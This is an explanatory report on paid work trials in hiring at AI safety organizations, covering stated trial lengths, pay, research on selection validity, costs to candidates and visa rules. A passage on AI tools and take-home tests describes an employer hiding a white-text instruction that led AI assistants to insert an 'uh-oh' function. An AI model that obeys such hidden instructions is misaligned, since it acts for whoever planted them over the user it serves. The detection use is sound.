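# Paid work trials in hiring at AI safety organizations

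## What is a paid work trial, and which AI safety organizations use one?

A paid work trial is a period of paid work with a team, after which the employer decides whether to offer the person a job. Several organizations in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, use trials to assess finalists. The length varies widely. METR's *Careers* page, as of December 2026, gives a typical length of about two days, while the default route to a job at Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, can take more than three months.

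People disagree about whether employers learn enough from a paid work trial to justify the demands on candidates, especially those who already have jobs. There is little public evidence. Organizations describe their hiring stages in a line or two, change them without announcing it, and leave old postings online for years, so a trial's stated terms are hard to interpret without knowing when they were published.

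### What counts as a trial

People in the field use "work trial" to mean different things. Some mean a take-home task or timed online exercise of two to eight hours, which a candidate can finish over a weekend. Others mean one to three days with the team before any offer, which someone with a job can usually manage by taking a little leave. Still others mean an arrangement of several months, which someone working full-time can accept only by leaving their job. People who disagree about whether work trials are reasonable may therefore be thinking of different arrangements.

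The weekend task is better called a work test, which is a set task of about one to ten hours, usually done at home, that an employer uses to screen candidates earlier in the process. Employers sometimes mix up the terms, even on official pages. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls its fourth hiring stage "Skills Assessment/Work Trial" on its undated page *Our Hiring Process*, but that stage is a work test in which candidates complete a paid assessment of five to ten hours and graders mark it anonymously. Anonymous marking is a fair sign of a work test, since an employer can't assess someone anonymously after a week together in the office.

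An extended trial is a second, longer trial of one to three months, for candidates who passed a short one. It resembles probation because in both, a person does paid work while a manager decides whether to keep them. Someone on probation already has the job, but the employer can dismiss them more easily during that period. A trialist, meaning a candidate on a work trial, has no offer yet, and the work ends unless the employer makes one. In the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at short notice anyway, the practical difference between a three-month trial and three months of probation is smaller.

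Fellowships are also distinct from work trials. Programmes such as MATS and Astra pay participants to do research for some weeks or months, and mentors see their work without having promised anyone a job. But some positions presented as fellowships serve largely as extended trials. In November 2026, for example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research, was offering visiting researcher positions that typically last ten weeks. Most of its team members first joined this way, which ARC recommends because it "allows both sides to ensure a great fit". ARC will also hire people directly into permanent positions, but the requirements are significantly higher.

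Ordinary contract work can also become an unplanned trial. An older METR application form, still online in September 2025, said that METR's operations lead had once used a similar form at another organization, contacted someone about a small project and liked the result. The person contacted later became a leader at a prominent organization in effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety groups have recruited.

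### Where the trial comes in the process

The usual order is application, screening, work test, interviews, trial, and decision. Organizations reorder or skip the early steps, but the trial comes late, after cheaper stages have removed most applicants.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers, described a short hiring process when it was recruiting for four roles in late 2024. Candidates filled in a form that took about ten minutes, then had a culture interview, a paid work test of two to eight hours, and a paid trial. Each step took candidates several times as long as the one before.

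FAR.AI, a research institute with more than 40 staff, gives the most detailed account. In *Research Lead* (2026), a listing from 24 April 2026, it tells candidates how long nearly every step takes:

1. The application needs one to two hours of preparation: a CV, a short statement of research direction, two or three pieces of past work and a note on why FAR.AI is a good home for the research.
2. Candidates who advance to a portfolio review write a fuller statement of one to two pages, which takes another hour and a half to two hours.
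3. A 60-minute call lets both sides judge fit.
4. A "research deep-day" takes about three and a half hours live, with an open talk to the research staff and two interview sessions.
5. The paid work trial lasts five days.
6. Reference calls and a decision panel follow.

FAR.AI estimates that its hiring process takes about 50 hours of the candidate's time over four to six weeks. If a trial day is eight hours long, the trial takes up 40 of those hours, or four-fifths of the total. The estimate comes from a listing for a senior post, and a junior one would require less preparation.

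Palisade Research later split its trial into two parts. Its listing for a remote *Research Lead*, online in October 2025, describes an introductory call and an interview with a team lead, followed by one paid trial day and then a paid trial period of one to two weeks. The trial day takes the place of a separate work test, so a clearly unsuited candidate spends one day on the trial rather than two weeks.

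### What each organization states

METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, has shortened its work trials from weeks to days. It began as a project inside ARC, and the version of its *General Expression of Interest* from that period describes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and then "optimally" a trial of one to four weeks. The posting's creation timestamp is 18 January 2023. METR (2026) still had it in its live job feed in June, with the trial wording unchanged. The older form that was online in September 2025 similarly describes a "few-week trial period" as the usual final stage.

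In a newer page, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, METR says it evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests" and usually holds an in-person trial as well, though it can be flexible about this. The page doesn't give the trial's length. By November 2026, METR's careers page listed an in-person trial of typically about two days, and the text was the same in December. METR also describes its process as "a combination or subset" of the listed stages, so some hires may skip the trial.

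The two-day figure is the better guide to what a candidate would face now, because the 2023 posting is for a roster that METR reviews occasionally, and METR tells people who want a job soon to apply to a specific opening. The change happened sometime between 2023 and late 2026, and METR gives no reason for it in any of these postings.

FAR.AI's trials also seem to be getting shorter, though not consistently. Its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) lists a paid trial of one to two weeks. The page is dated April 2022, three months before FAR.AI says it was founded, so the wording is probably somewhat later. The April 2026 listing for a research lead has a five-day trial. In June 2026, FAR.AI's own site still listed one to two weeks for a *Senior Research Engineer*, after a 72-minute programming assessment, a screening call and two interviews. The latest listing, for a *Research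 Scientist* in August 2026, has a trial of up to one week. Either the length depends on the role or FAR.AI updates its listings at different times, so a candidate who sees "1-2 weeks" could reasonably ask whether it still applies.

Lightcone asks for the longest trial. Its undated hiring post for a designer, a campus manager and a generalist mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, so the post can't be older than that. By default, Lightcone runs a trial of one to two weeks and then, if it expects things to work out, an extended trial of one to three months. Together these come to about five to fifteen weeks of work before a permanent offer. Lightcone calls this "quite negotiable" because many people can't do a three-month trial without quitting their job, and so need a firmer offer first. The other organizations don't mention a firmer offer as a solution, only flexibility in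 general or some other way to test fit.

Palisade Research has listed paid work trials of one to three weeks across its postings. For office roles in late 2024, it wanted "ideally 1-3 weeks", but acknowledged that this was "a big ask" and offered to adapt. For a contractor role that was online by November 2024, it listed a paid trial of one to two weeks after an interview and an optional coding test.

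PIBBSS, which supports research on the parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, planned loosely defined work trials. In *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles*, Ammann (2024) announced trials for April, May and early June of that year without specifying a length or job description. The trials would vary with each person's interests and availability. PIBBSS had three full-time staff at the time and was looking for people who could help shape its direction, which may be why it left these details open.

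| Organization and date | Length | Place | Pay | If the candidate cannot attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, general-interest posting, created January 2023, live June 2026 | 1–4 weeks | Not stated | Not stated for the trial; hourly pay for work tests over one hour | Works out arrangements with each candidate |
| METR, researcher posting, March 2026 | Not stated | In person | Not stated | Can be flexible |
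| METR, careers page, December 2026 | Typically about 2 days | In person | Paid, subject to visa and other restrictions; travel and lodging reimbursed | Not stated |
| Lightcone, hiring post, after April 2025 | 1–2 weeks, then 1–3 months | Not stated | Not stated | Negotiable; firmer offer possible |
| FAR.AI, *Research Lead*, April 2026 | 5 days | Not stated | Paid | Will discuss alternatives |
| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist*, August 2026 | Up to 1 week | Not stated | Paid | May find other ways to test fit |
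| Palisade Research, office roles, late 2024 | Ideally 1–3 weeks | Not stated | Paid | Open to adapting |
| Palisade Research, remote research lead, October 2025 | 1 day, then 1–2 weeks | Not stated; the job is remote | Paid | Not stated |
| PIBBSS, in the post by Ammann, April 2024 | Varies | Not stated | Intends to pay for work done | Depends on availability |

None of these postings gives a rate for the trial. FAR.AI advertises the research lead role at $170,000 to $270,000 a year. Five days at that rate would come to roughly $3,300 to $5,200, but FAR.AI does not promise to base trial pay on the salary. Lightcone's post does not mention trial pay, which may be an oversight in an informal post, but a candidate should still settle pay before agreeing to three months. Under METR's visa condition, candidates who travel from abroad without permission to work may not be able to accept wages,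 so their trial could be unpaid apart from flights and hotel.

The column on place also has gaps. Only METR specifies that the trial happens in person. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and Palisade's 2025 role was remote, so some of their trials are presumably remote too. Candidates in those trials wouldn't have to travel, but they would still need to take days away from any other job.

### Apollo Research and Redwood Research

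Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is not in the table because its published hiring process has no work trial, though people sometimes assume it uses them. As of November 2026, its *Careers at Apollo* page lists a review of the CV and application questions, a 30-minute screening call, a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, typically three hour-long interviews for the specific role, and a final hour with the leadership before an offer. The calls, task and interviews take about seven hours at most, compared with the 50 hours FAR.AI estimates for a research lead. To approximate the job without a trial, Apollo ties the take-home task to "real on-the-job tasks" and builds the role interviews around actual engineering, research, governance or operations work.

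There is also no sign that Apollo Research has recently dropped a trial. Its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* posting, online in October 2025, has nearly the same stages, with a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview. Apollo's 2023 hiring announcement did not describe the stages, so it is unknown whether Apollo used a trial in its first months.

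Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their overseers, may use work trials, but the public evidence for this comes from outside critics, who reported in 2023 that some had lasted for months. As of November 2026, Redwood's careers page describes the people it wants and links to its open roles, but doesn't explain how it chooses among applicants. Its *Member of Technical Staff* posting, which was on a job board in May 2026, covers the research and the required skills but doesn't mention hiring stages. Redwood was recruiting in November 2026, when the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours listed five open roles on its *Redwood Research* page, including two research posts at $350,000 to $850,000 a year. An applicant would have to ask Redwood whether it still runs trials, and on what terms.

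## Why do organizations use trials, and how much does a trial reveal?

Employers who run work trials mostly say they do it because interviews don't show how someone works. A candidate can talk well for an hour about past projects and still be poor at deciding what to do next, and a trial lets the employer watch those decisions. Employers can't easily tell whether trials lead to better hires, because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

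### The reasons employers give

Linear, a start-up that makes project-tracking software, says in an undated post that all its staff, from engineers to executives, went through a paid trial of two to five days. It found it hard to judge from interviews whether someone takes initiative, has good taste and approaches problems productively. It also thinks conventional interviews don't show whether a person can adapt to a start-up, where roles and problems are less defined than at a large company.

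A trialist at Linear works with a few future colleagues on a real project, or something close to one. The trialist leads a check-in partway through and presents the result at the end. The colleagues write their feedback separately and vote before they discuss it. Any vote short of a "strong yes" counts as a no.

Linear credits trials with helping it grow to more than 50 people over four years with 96% retention. This is weak evidence that trials improve hiring. People can stay in a job without doing it well, and since everyone at Linear did a trial, they can't be compared with colleagues hired without one. Candidates also need strong support from their interviewers to reach the trial, so the interviews may explain some of these results.

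Some employers use trials because they can't yet say exactly what the job is. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, tried out generalist research analysts for three months in 2018. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that much of the analysts' work was new to the organization, so staff couldn't explain it by pointing to past examples. The same is true of a lot of AI safety research, where part of a new hire's job is to work out which questions are worth asking.

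Small teams also worry about fit. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a small group with offices in Berlin, ran trial weeks around the same time as Open Philanthropy. Its staff had learned from experience that small teams have trouble coping with friction between colleagues, and they wanted to meet candidates in person before hiring.

Candidates also learn from trials. Linear argues that companies usually tell applicants little about themselves, and that a few days inside the company help a candidate decide whether to join. Hoover (2026), in *Out*, describes how Foxglove, which makes a platform for robotics developers, asked Ellis Neder to work there for a few days when he interviewed to be head of design. He was reluctant to spend the time, but he took days off, flew to San Francisco and ended up loving it, partly because he could see how fast the team moved.

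A hiring manager with over ten years' experience in effective altruism writes in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* that they typically learned most from watching people attempt something as close as possible to the actual job, even when the job depended on soft skills. For example, candidates for adviser roles at 80,000 Hours take a test of about two hours, mostly on a call with a staff member discussing people they might advise. This supports the principle behind work trials but weakens the case for long ones. If two hours are enough to see how someone thinks about advising, an employer needs a trial only for qualities that take longer to appear.

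### AI tools and take-home tests

AI tools can now complete many take-home tests, which gives employers another reason to use trials. Orosz (2025), in *Tech hiring*, reports an informal experiment by Herval Freire, head of engineering at the start-up maestro.dev. Freire gave about 20 promising candidates a coding exercise and allowed them to use AI if they disclosed it. He also hid an instruction in white text, telling any AI assistant to add a function that returned "uh-oh". Only four candidates finished. All four submissions contained the function, although three candidates had written that they didn't use AI and the fourth admitted to using it only for documentation.

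This matters in AI safety because take-home tests are common there. The tests at Epoch AI and Apollo Research, for example, would be vulnerable if the employer wanted to know what candidates can do unaided. Orosz notes that remote companies with paid trial weeks seem to have avoided the problem. Employee Benefit News' *Hiring managers use work trials as AI resumes make interviews harder* describes other employers turning to trials.

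A cheaper response is to let candidates use AI and assess how well they use it. Fortune (2025) reports that ChargeLab, which makes software for charging electric vehicles, noticed that candidates were avoiding AI tools for fear of a penalty. The company redesigned its take-home exercises and now encourages candidates to use the tools.

A trial may also be too short to expose someone who depends on AI. Freire thought that a new hire could produce passable code for a week or even a month before hitting a problem that the AI couldn't fix. He said this in spring 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so that problem may now come later. Another company in Orosz's article took about two weeks to dismiss a senior data engineer who had used three AI tools to get through the interviews. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes someone who appears to work for a testing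 company as saying that managers tend to notice within two to three weeks that a new hire can't tackle unfamiliar problems alone. These are anecdotes, and the testing company has a commercial interest, but they all suggest that METR's typical two-day trial would be too short to catch a determined faker.

Dependence on AI may not be a reason to mark down a trialist who would have the same AI agents on the job. The trial measures what the person and the agents can do together, which is what the employer will be paying for. But the finished work becomes a poorer guide to the person's own contribution. A supervisor would learn more from how the trialist chose the task, whether they noticed when an agent's result was wrong, and whether they could explain and change the work afterwards. Agents might make short trials more informative, since a trialist who can finish a small project in two days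 has to make more of these decisions while someone is watching. But a trialist who is new to the employer's tools could spend much of those two days learning them.

### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round is the best-documented use of a long trial by an organization close to AI safety. In February, Open Philanthropy announced openings for research analysts. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a paid, three-month, in-person trial, and 12 of them started in September. It hired four of the 12. It also hired one applicant without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

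The trial mixed work projects with seminars and group activities, including a forecasting workshop. Nearly every trialist evaluated the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, which let staff compare people on the same task. Each trialist also did at least one project suited to their likely research specialty.

In most cases, staff didn't feel they had a good read on a candidate until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser thought they could improve the process, but doubted that they could get a good read on most late-stage candidates much sooner than four to six weeks in.

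If that estimate applied elsewhere, most of the trials that AI safety organizations now run would be too short for the employer to judge whether someone was right for the job. FAR.AI's five days and METR's two would fall far short, and only Lightcone's extended trial would clearly be long enough. But Open Philanthropy had unusual difficulties, because staff were still working out what the analysts should do and had no finished examples to show trialists what good work looked like. Muehlhauser admits that this left trialists unsure how staff would evaluate them. An engineer who joins an established project for a week has a clearer task, and the supervisor knows what a good result would be.

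Some of the trial tasks also turned out to be frustrating and gave staff little information, so better tasks might have shortened the two-month trial. Choosing them involved a trade-off that Open Philanthropy had already faced with its earlier work tests. The tests it adapted from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years, seemed fairer and more reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

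Open Philanthropy decided against another programme of that size because trialists found it more stressful than staff had realized and the lack of training materials was a bigger problem than expected. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organization would probably try out far fewer people a year and customize each trial more.

### The Effective Altruism Foundation's trial week

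EAF ran a smaller, faster round to hire an operations analyst and a research analyst, and received 66 applications in two weeks. In the first stage, applicants submitted a CV, filled in a form with 13 long questions and took a 40-minute test of general mental ability, the capacity for reasoning that intelligence tests measure. Candidates who passed took one or two work tests and then had two 45-minute interviews.

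Four people reached the trial week, three in Berlin and one remotely. Research candidates worked on two projects with their potential supervisor, and operations candidates on five. Each trialist also met every staff member individually, and EAF called their references. EAF then made two offers and gave a third person an extended trial. The round took about 400 hours of staff time, including the time spent designing the process, and staff expected a future round to need about 250.

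The staff were convinced that the trial week was very useful, but they had learned little new from the interviews. Some of the trial tasks were underspecified, especially for the remote trialist. Staff were considering letting candidates choose between a one-week and a four-week trial. They also valued the reference checks, which drew on months or years of someone's work and took far less time than a trial.

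EAF published correlations between performance in its first stage and on its work test. Operations candidates who did well in the first stage tended to do well on the work test too, with a correlation of 0.57, while the correlation for research candidates was −0.06. These results don't establish that research talent is harder to spot from an application, because only about nine research candidates and seven operations candidates took the work tests. With nine people, a standard 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6, so the true correlation for research candidates could be as high as the one for operations.

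EAF didn't analyse the trial week in this way because so few people took part. Its staff also said they couldn't tell how well any of their measures predicted job performance. Their confidence in the trial week is therefore based on their own impressions, as is Open Philanthropy's two-month estimate.

### What research on hiring has found

Psychologists have spent about a century comparing hiring methods by their predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's result and later job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of this research. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job as a test, predicted performance slightly better than structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same prepared questions and the answers are scored. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems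 in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared those figures with the lower estimates they had published in 2022.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No estimate |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Suppose an employer picks the higher scorer of two random applicants. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the employer would pick the better worker about 61% of the time using a method with a validity of 0.33 and about 64% of the time using one with a validity of 0.42, compared with 50% when choosing at random.

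Many of the estimates fell because researchers had been overcorrecting for a problem called range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the staff it can study all have similar scores, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers adjust their figures upwards to compensate. They had based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, where range restriction can be severe. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, most of whom had not been selected using the test. Sackett and colleagues showed that range restriction is usually small in such studies, so the standard adjustment had inflated the results.

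The figure for work samples must have fallen for a different reason, because Schmidt and Hunter hadn't been able to adjust it for range restriction. Newer data are the more likely explanation. When EAF's staff designed their hiring round, they had already noticed that work tests did far worse in a 2016 update of the 1998 study.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. In the middle 80% of settings, it ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews, while the bottom of the range for work samples is 0.21. A cautious employer might therefore prefer a work sample despite its lower average, but the quality of the particular test or interview probably matters more than which of the two an employer chooses.

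### How far the research applies to trials

A work trial only loosely resembles the job tryouts that Schmidt and Hunter describe. In those tryouts, employers hired people with minimal screening, watched them for six to eight months, and dismissed those who fell below a set standard. A work trial is much shorter, and the trialists have already passed several rounds of screening.

How much a trial reveals depends heavily on the screening before it. A tryout's validity can come partly from identifying people who are plainly unsuited to the job, and a good hiring process removes most of them before the trial. The finalists are alike in whatever the earlier stages measured, so the trial helps only if it measures something else. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that adding a job tryout to a mental ability test raised validity only from 0.51 to 0.58, even though a tryout alone had a validity of 0.44.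 An employer that already uses good work tests and structured interviews would probably gain even less from a trial.

A short trial may also measure how well someone performs when trying their hardest, rather than how they typically perform over a long period. Sackett and colleagues call these maximum and typical performance. They give the example of soldiers repairing a radio while an observer fills in a checklist, a situation in which most would make their best effort. A trialist with two days to win a job is in a similar position. Few people can keep up that effort for three months, so a longer trial should give a better idea of how someone normally works.

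Trials may work better than tryouts in one respect. Schmidt and Hunter found that supervisors dislike dismissing mediocre performers and gradually lower their standards to avoid it. Turning down a trialist should be easier, since it doesn't mean dismissing anyone. A rule like Linear's, which requires a strong yes, makes hiring a mediocre candidate even less likely. Longer trials presumably increase the pressure to be lenient, because colleagues get to know the trialist and may feel bad about rejecting them.

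The best way to find out how much a trial reveals would be to compare trial results with later performance, but employers see later performance only for the people they hire. In a comment on *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, another hiring manager complains that they never find out how good the rejected candidates were. In a reply, someone suggests letting a few randomly chosen rejects through to the next stage to see how they do. That would take little effort after a work test, but after a trial the next stage is the job itself, so the employer would have to hire someone it had just decided to reject.

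Another reply is to follow rejected candidates' careers, which is feasible in a small field where people often apply to several similar organizations. If someone a lab turned down does excellent work elsewhere, the lab may have made a mistake, although the other job could suit the person better. Open Philanthropy had some reason to do this, because Muehlhauser suspected that several of the candidates it couldn't take on might have excelled there, and it was helping some of the strongest find work elsewhere. Even with careful tracking, one round would give only a dozen careers to compare, so organizations would have to pool several years of records to learn much about how well trials predict performance.

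## What does a trial cost candidates, and who is shut out?

A candidate with a job usually has to take annual leave to do a trial. METR's typical two days would fit into a long weekend, but FAR.AI's five days would use up a week of leave, and few employers would give anyone the five to fifteen weeks off that Lightcone's default route requires. Trial pay makes up for only some of what candidates give up.

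### What pay covers

If a candidate takes unpaid leave, trial pay replaces the wages they lose, provided the rate is close to their salary. If they use paid leave, they receive both their salary and the trial pay for those days, but they use up holiday that the pay can't replace.

Candidates need more time off work if they apply to several organizations, as people in a small field often do. Based on recent listings, trials at METR, FAR.AI and Palisade Research would take about 13 to 18 working days in total. Someone with 15 days of leave a year might not have enough for all three.

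Employers can reimburse travel, as METR does for its in-person trial. Money is less help to candidates who care for someone at home. A parent could spend trial wages on extra childcare, but a single parent, or someone looking after a sick relative, may have nobody to take over for a week while they work in another city.

Most people don't want their employer to know they are job hunting until they have an offer. A trial is harder to hide than an interview, since the candidate has to explain a longer absence and may meet people who know their colleagues. In 2023, Redwood ran a shared office that also hosted ARC and OpenAI staff, so an employee of either would have struggled to hide a trial there. Reference checks add to the risk if the hiring organization insists on speaking to the candidate's current manager.

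The risk is probably smaller for people moving between organizations in effective altruism. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said managers in the movement are much less likely than others to take it personally when staff look elsewhere. Managers at a bank or a large technology company may be less understanding.

Many employment contracts forbid outside work without permission, and they still apply during leave. Pay can make this problem worse by making the trial look like a second job. Technical staff may also have signed agreements giving their employer rights over related inventions, which could lead to a dispute about code or research they produce on a trial. Candidates could ask their employer for permission, but that would reveal the trial.

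Leaving a job for a trial is a bigger risk, and wages for the trial alone don't cover it. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy offered its 2018 trialists a salary, health insurance, and help with housing and moving, plus three months of severance if they didn't get an offer. A rejected trialist would therefore have had about six months' income from the start of the trial.

Pay also gives employers a reason not to waste candidates' time. In the forum post *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*, Vaipan, who was finishing a PhD in history, describes getting as far as the fifth round without an offer, and doing the tasks for free more than half the time. Vaipan suspected that organizations were using the work, but later clarified that this was only an impression. Several people who hire in effective altruism replied that they always pay for longer tests.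 One argued that pay matters more for trials, which are longer and more likely to produce work the employer can use. The same person added that having to pay encourages employers to invite only finalists they are excited about.

### Candidates who already have jobs

A forum commenter who had talked to software developers about these jobs warned an employer that a required trial would be a deal-breaker for many. When asked what percentage would be put off, the commenter gave no figure and said the question was more about who a trial would intimidate. Many of the best candidates have jobs and are considering several openings, so they can avoid the ones that require a trial. The commenter had just hired someone who was working full-time and, they assumed, couldn't have done a trial without quitting. They had also often heard from candidates who didn't apply because of a strict requirement in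 the advertisement and later learned that the employer didn't really care about it.

EAF was considering a four-week trial and eight weeks of advertising instead of two. Another commenter calculated that a hiring round, which had taken about two months, would then take at least 17 weeks. Since two of the four trialists had received offers, the commenter argued that EAF would be asking most people to quit their jobs for a 50% chance of a new one. The commenter also thought that candidates who chose the one-week option would be at a disadvantage because they would have much less time to prove themselves.

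The calculation leaves out EAF's third trialist, who received an extended trial and so still had a chance. But the basic point is right. Someone who quits for a four-week trial with an even chance of an offer, and who would need three months to find another job if rejected, would lose about six weeks' wages on average. The trial pay doesn't offset this, because it only replaces what they would have earned in those four weeks. Severance like Open Philanthropy's would cover the loss.

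This objection is much weaker against trials of a few days. The person who started one forum debate said they were mainly worried about trials of one to three months, which they saw becoming more common. They thought these trials require candidates to give up their existing job without getting medium-term security in return.

Long trials may put off the people AI safety organizations most want to hire. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed more than ten hiring managers at organizations working on technical research, policy and communications. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. The profiles BlueDot drew up from the interviews include engineers who have shipped high-quality code in demanding environments, researchers with established reputations and policy specialists who have worked directly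 with government.

People with these track records usually have jobs, often well-paid ones, though BlueDot's post isn't about trials and doesn't say how many suitable candidates are employed. The organizations in the interviews had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they were already asking many candidates to take a pay cut. Candidates who left a job for a long trial would also risk a period of unemployment.

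Willingness to risk quitting a job for a trial is a poor measure of commitment to the work, though an employer might treat it as one. It also depends on a candidate's savings, family responsibilities and visa. A senior engineer with large savings may find it easier to quit than a less experienced person who cares just as much about AI risk.

Open Philanthropy had worried that its demanding process would drive good candidates away, but fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. Muehlhauser took this as a sign that the organization might have missed fewer qualified people than it had feared. The figure is weak evidence of how many people the three-month trial deterred, though. It excludes people who read about the trial and never applied, as well as applicants who stopped replying, and most of the applicants it includes were rejected before they had to decide whether to take part. Five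 of the 17 people invited to the trial didn't take part, but Muehlhauser doesn't explain why, and their reasons may have had nothing to do with the trial's demands.

### Stress and the criticism of Redwood

Trialists can find it stressful to work for weeks while colleagues decide whether to keep them, as Open Philanthropy learned from its own trialists. The most detailed public complaint about this is an assessment of Redwood Research that anonymous critics published on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. They wrote that trials at organizations connected to effective altruism usually lasted weeks, but that they had heard of Redwood trials lasting several months, up to four. They also wrote that several trialists had felt stressed by the pressure and uncertainty.

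The critics didn't want Redwood to abandon trials. They acknowledged that trials were among the more reliable ways for both sides to judge fit, and that this might justify the cost. They recommended that Redwood:

- standardize the length of trials and keep them as short as practical;
- tell trialists clearly what it expected of them;
- set up a formal review process and give trialists more support;
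- consider making job offers sooner.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims. The critics based them on conversations with current and former staff and people who had spent time around Redwood's office, and they left out some details to protect their sources. The forum's moderators advised readers to look for corroboration before changing their minds much. The critics didn't say how many trials had lasted for months, so the four-month case may have been unusual.

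Redwood's chief executive at the time replied in the comments, and shared many of the critics' concerns but disagreed with other parts of their assessment. The chief executive wrote that Redwood had tried to grow too quickly, which strained its inexperienced managers and contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time there. The reply added that a smaller staff should allow better management of each person. It didn't mention work trials, so it neither confirmed nor disputed the four-month figure.

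Other comments partly support the complaint about communication. Someone from ARC Evals, the project that became METR, was socially close to Redwood and defended much of its work, but still advised it to make expectations for trials clear. They had made their recommendations to Redwood before and thought it had mostly accepted them. Another commenter learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short-term contract early, and got no response when they contacted several staff to check. They called this very uncharacteristic and, after talking to one of Redwood's leaders, attributed it to a communication problem. All of this is from 2023, so Redwood may have changed its practice since.

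### The case for asking candidates anyway

Nobody has to apply for a job that requires a trial. One forum commenter who sometimes helps organizations with hiring argued that a demanding process isn't an abuse of power when nobody depends on the employer. The employer will attract fewer candidates, but it is entitled to make that trade-off.

This is a good answer to the charge that trials are coercive, at least for people who can comfortably stay in their current position. It is weaker for someone who has already quit, or whose permission to stay in the country depends on finding a job. It also doesn't show that the trade-off is good for the employer, which never hears from most of the people it deters. If many organizations in a small field require long trials, a candidate who can't do them has few other places to apply.

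Some candidates want a trial. The commenter who called trials a deal-breaker for many had asked for one before taking their current job. Someone with a secure job may find it worth spending a few days with the new team to learn whether the new job is a bad fit before they resign. A longer trial can defeat this purpose if they have to resign to take part.

Trials may also help people without elite credentials. One commenter who defended them said they give a chance to candidates who didn't attend a famous British or American university, and that many job seekers aren't employed anyway. Another agreed that trials take a lot of time and disrupt the lives of people with ordinary jobs, but found them much more informative than interviews. This commenter couldn't imagine hiring anyone, or accepting a long-term job, without one. They argued that trials are most useful when the employer knows little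 about a candidate, and expected employers to rely more on personal connections without them.

Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that a trial does little for outsiders if few of them reach it. Of the 58 applicants who did best on its work tests, 90% had heard about the job through multiple sources in its existing networks, and none had come from cold outreach. At least 10 of the 17 people invited to the trial had also come through those networks. A work test that takes a few hours can give many more unknown candidates a chance to show what they can do, because only the few who pass it reach the trial. For those few, though, the trial may matter a great deal, especially if the other finalists already have friends at the organization.

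### Visas

Visa restrictions on trial pay, like those METR mentions, could affect many candidates. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2018, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its work tests, needed a visa to work in the United States.

The B-1 visa is for short business visits. A 2004 version of the U.S. State Department's manual for consular officers bars B-1 visitors from receiving a salary from an American source for services connected with their visit, but lets them accept reasonable travel and living expenses. Temple University's *Payments To B-1 And WB Visitors* applies the same restriction to business visitors who enter under the visa waiver programme, and specifically rules out paid temporary research positions. An organization can't avoid this restriction by calling the trialist a contractor, because B-1 visitors can't work as independent contractors either, according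 to North Carolina Central University's *immigration guide*.

One exception might cover part of a short trial. The statute quoted in the University of Richmond's *Honoraria Payment* lets visitors accept a fee for a "usual academic activity" lasting up to nine days at one institution, if they have accepted such payments from no more than five institutions in the previous six months. The University of California lists nonprofit research organizations among those that can pay, and many AI safety groups are nonprofits that do research. A fee for giving a talk would fit the exception better than wages for a week on the team's project, so an organization should get legal advice before relying on it for a trial.

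Refusing payment may not solve the problem, because immigration rules also restrict what unpaid work visitors can do. Candidates who do the trial remotely from abroad avoid the American visa rules, but their own country's tax and employment laws still apply.

Foreigners who already live in the United States face different limits. Those on an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire skilled workers, can generally work only for an employer that has filed a petition for them, so a week's paid trial elsewhere could put their status at risk. International students usually need authorization for practical training, and exchange visitors on J visas need their sponsor's approval. Wabash College's *NON-RESIDENT ALIEN (NRA) Legal-to-Pay Guide* requires such paperwork from both groups before the college will pay them even an honorarium. Citizens and permanent residents face none of these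 restrictions.

The United Kingdom has similar restrictions. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs multi-day trials, replied to Vaipan that the organization always offers to pay when it legally can, but that visa rules sometimes prevent this when candidates travel to the UK without a work visa.

### Employee or contractor

A trialist who can legally accept pay may be an employee or an independent contractor. Under American federal law, employees are entitled to a minimum wage and, in many jobs, overtime pay, while contractors aren't. On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for telling them apart, which takes effect on 22 January 2027. The test is whether the worker is really in business for themselves or depends economically on the employer. The two main factors are how much control each side has over the work and whether the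 worker can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Other factors that can count are the skill required, how permanent the relationship is, and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production.

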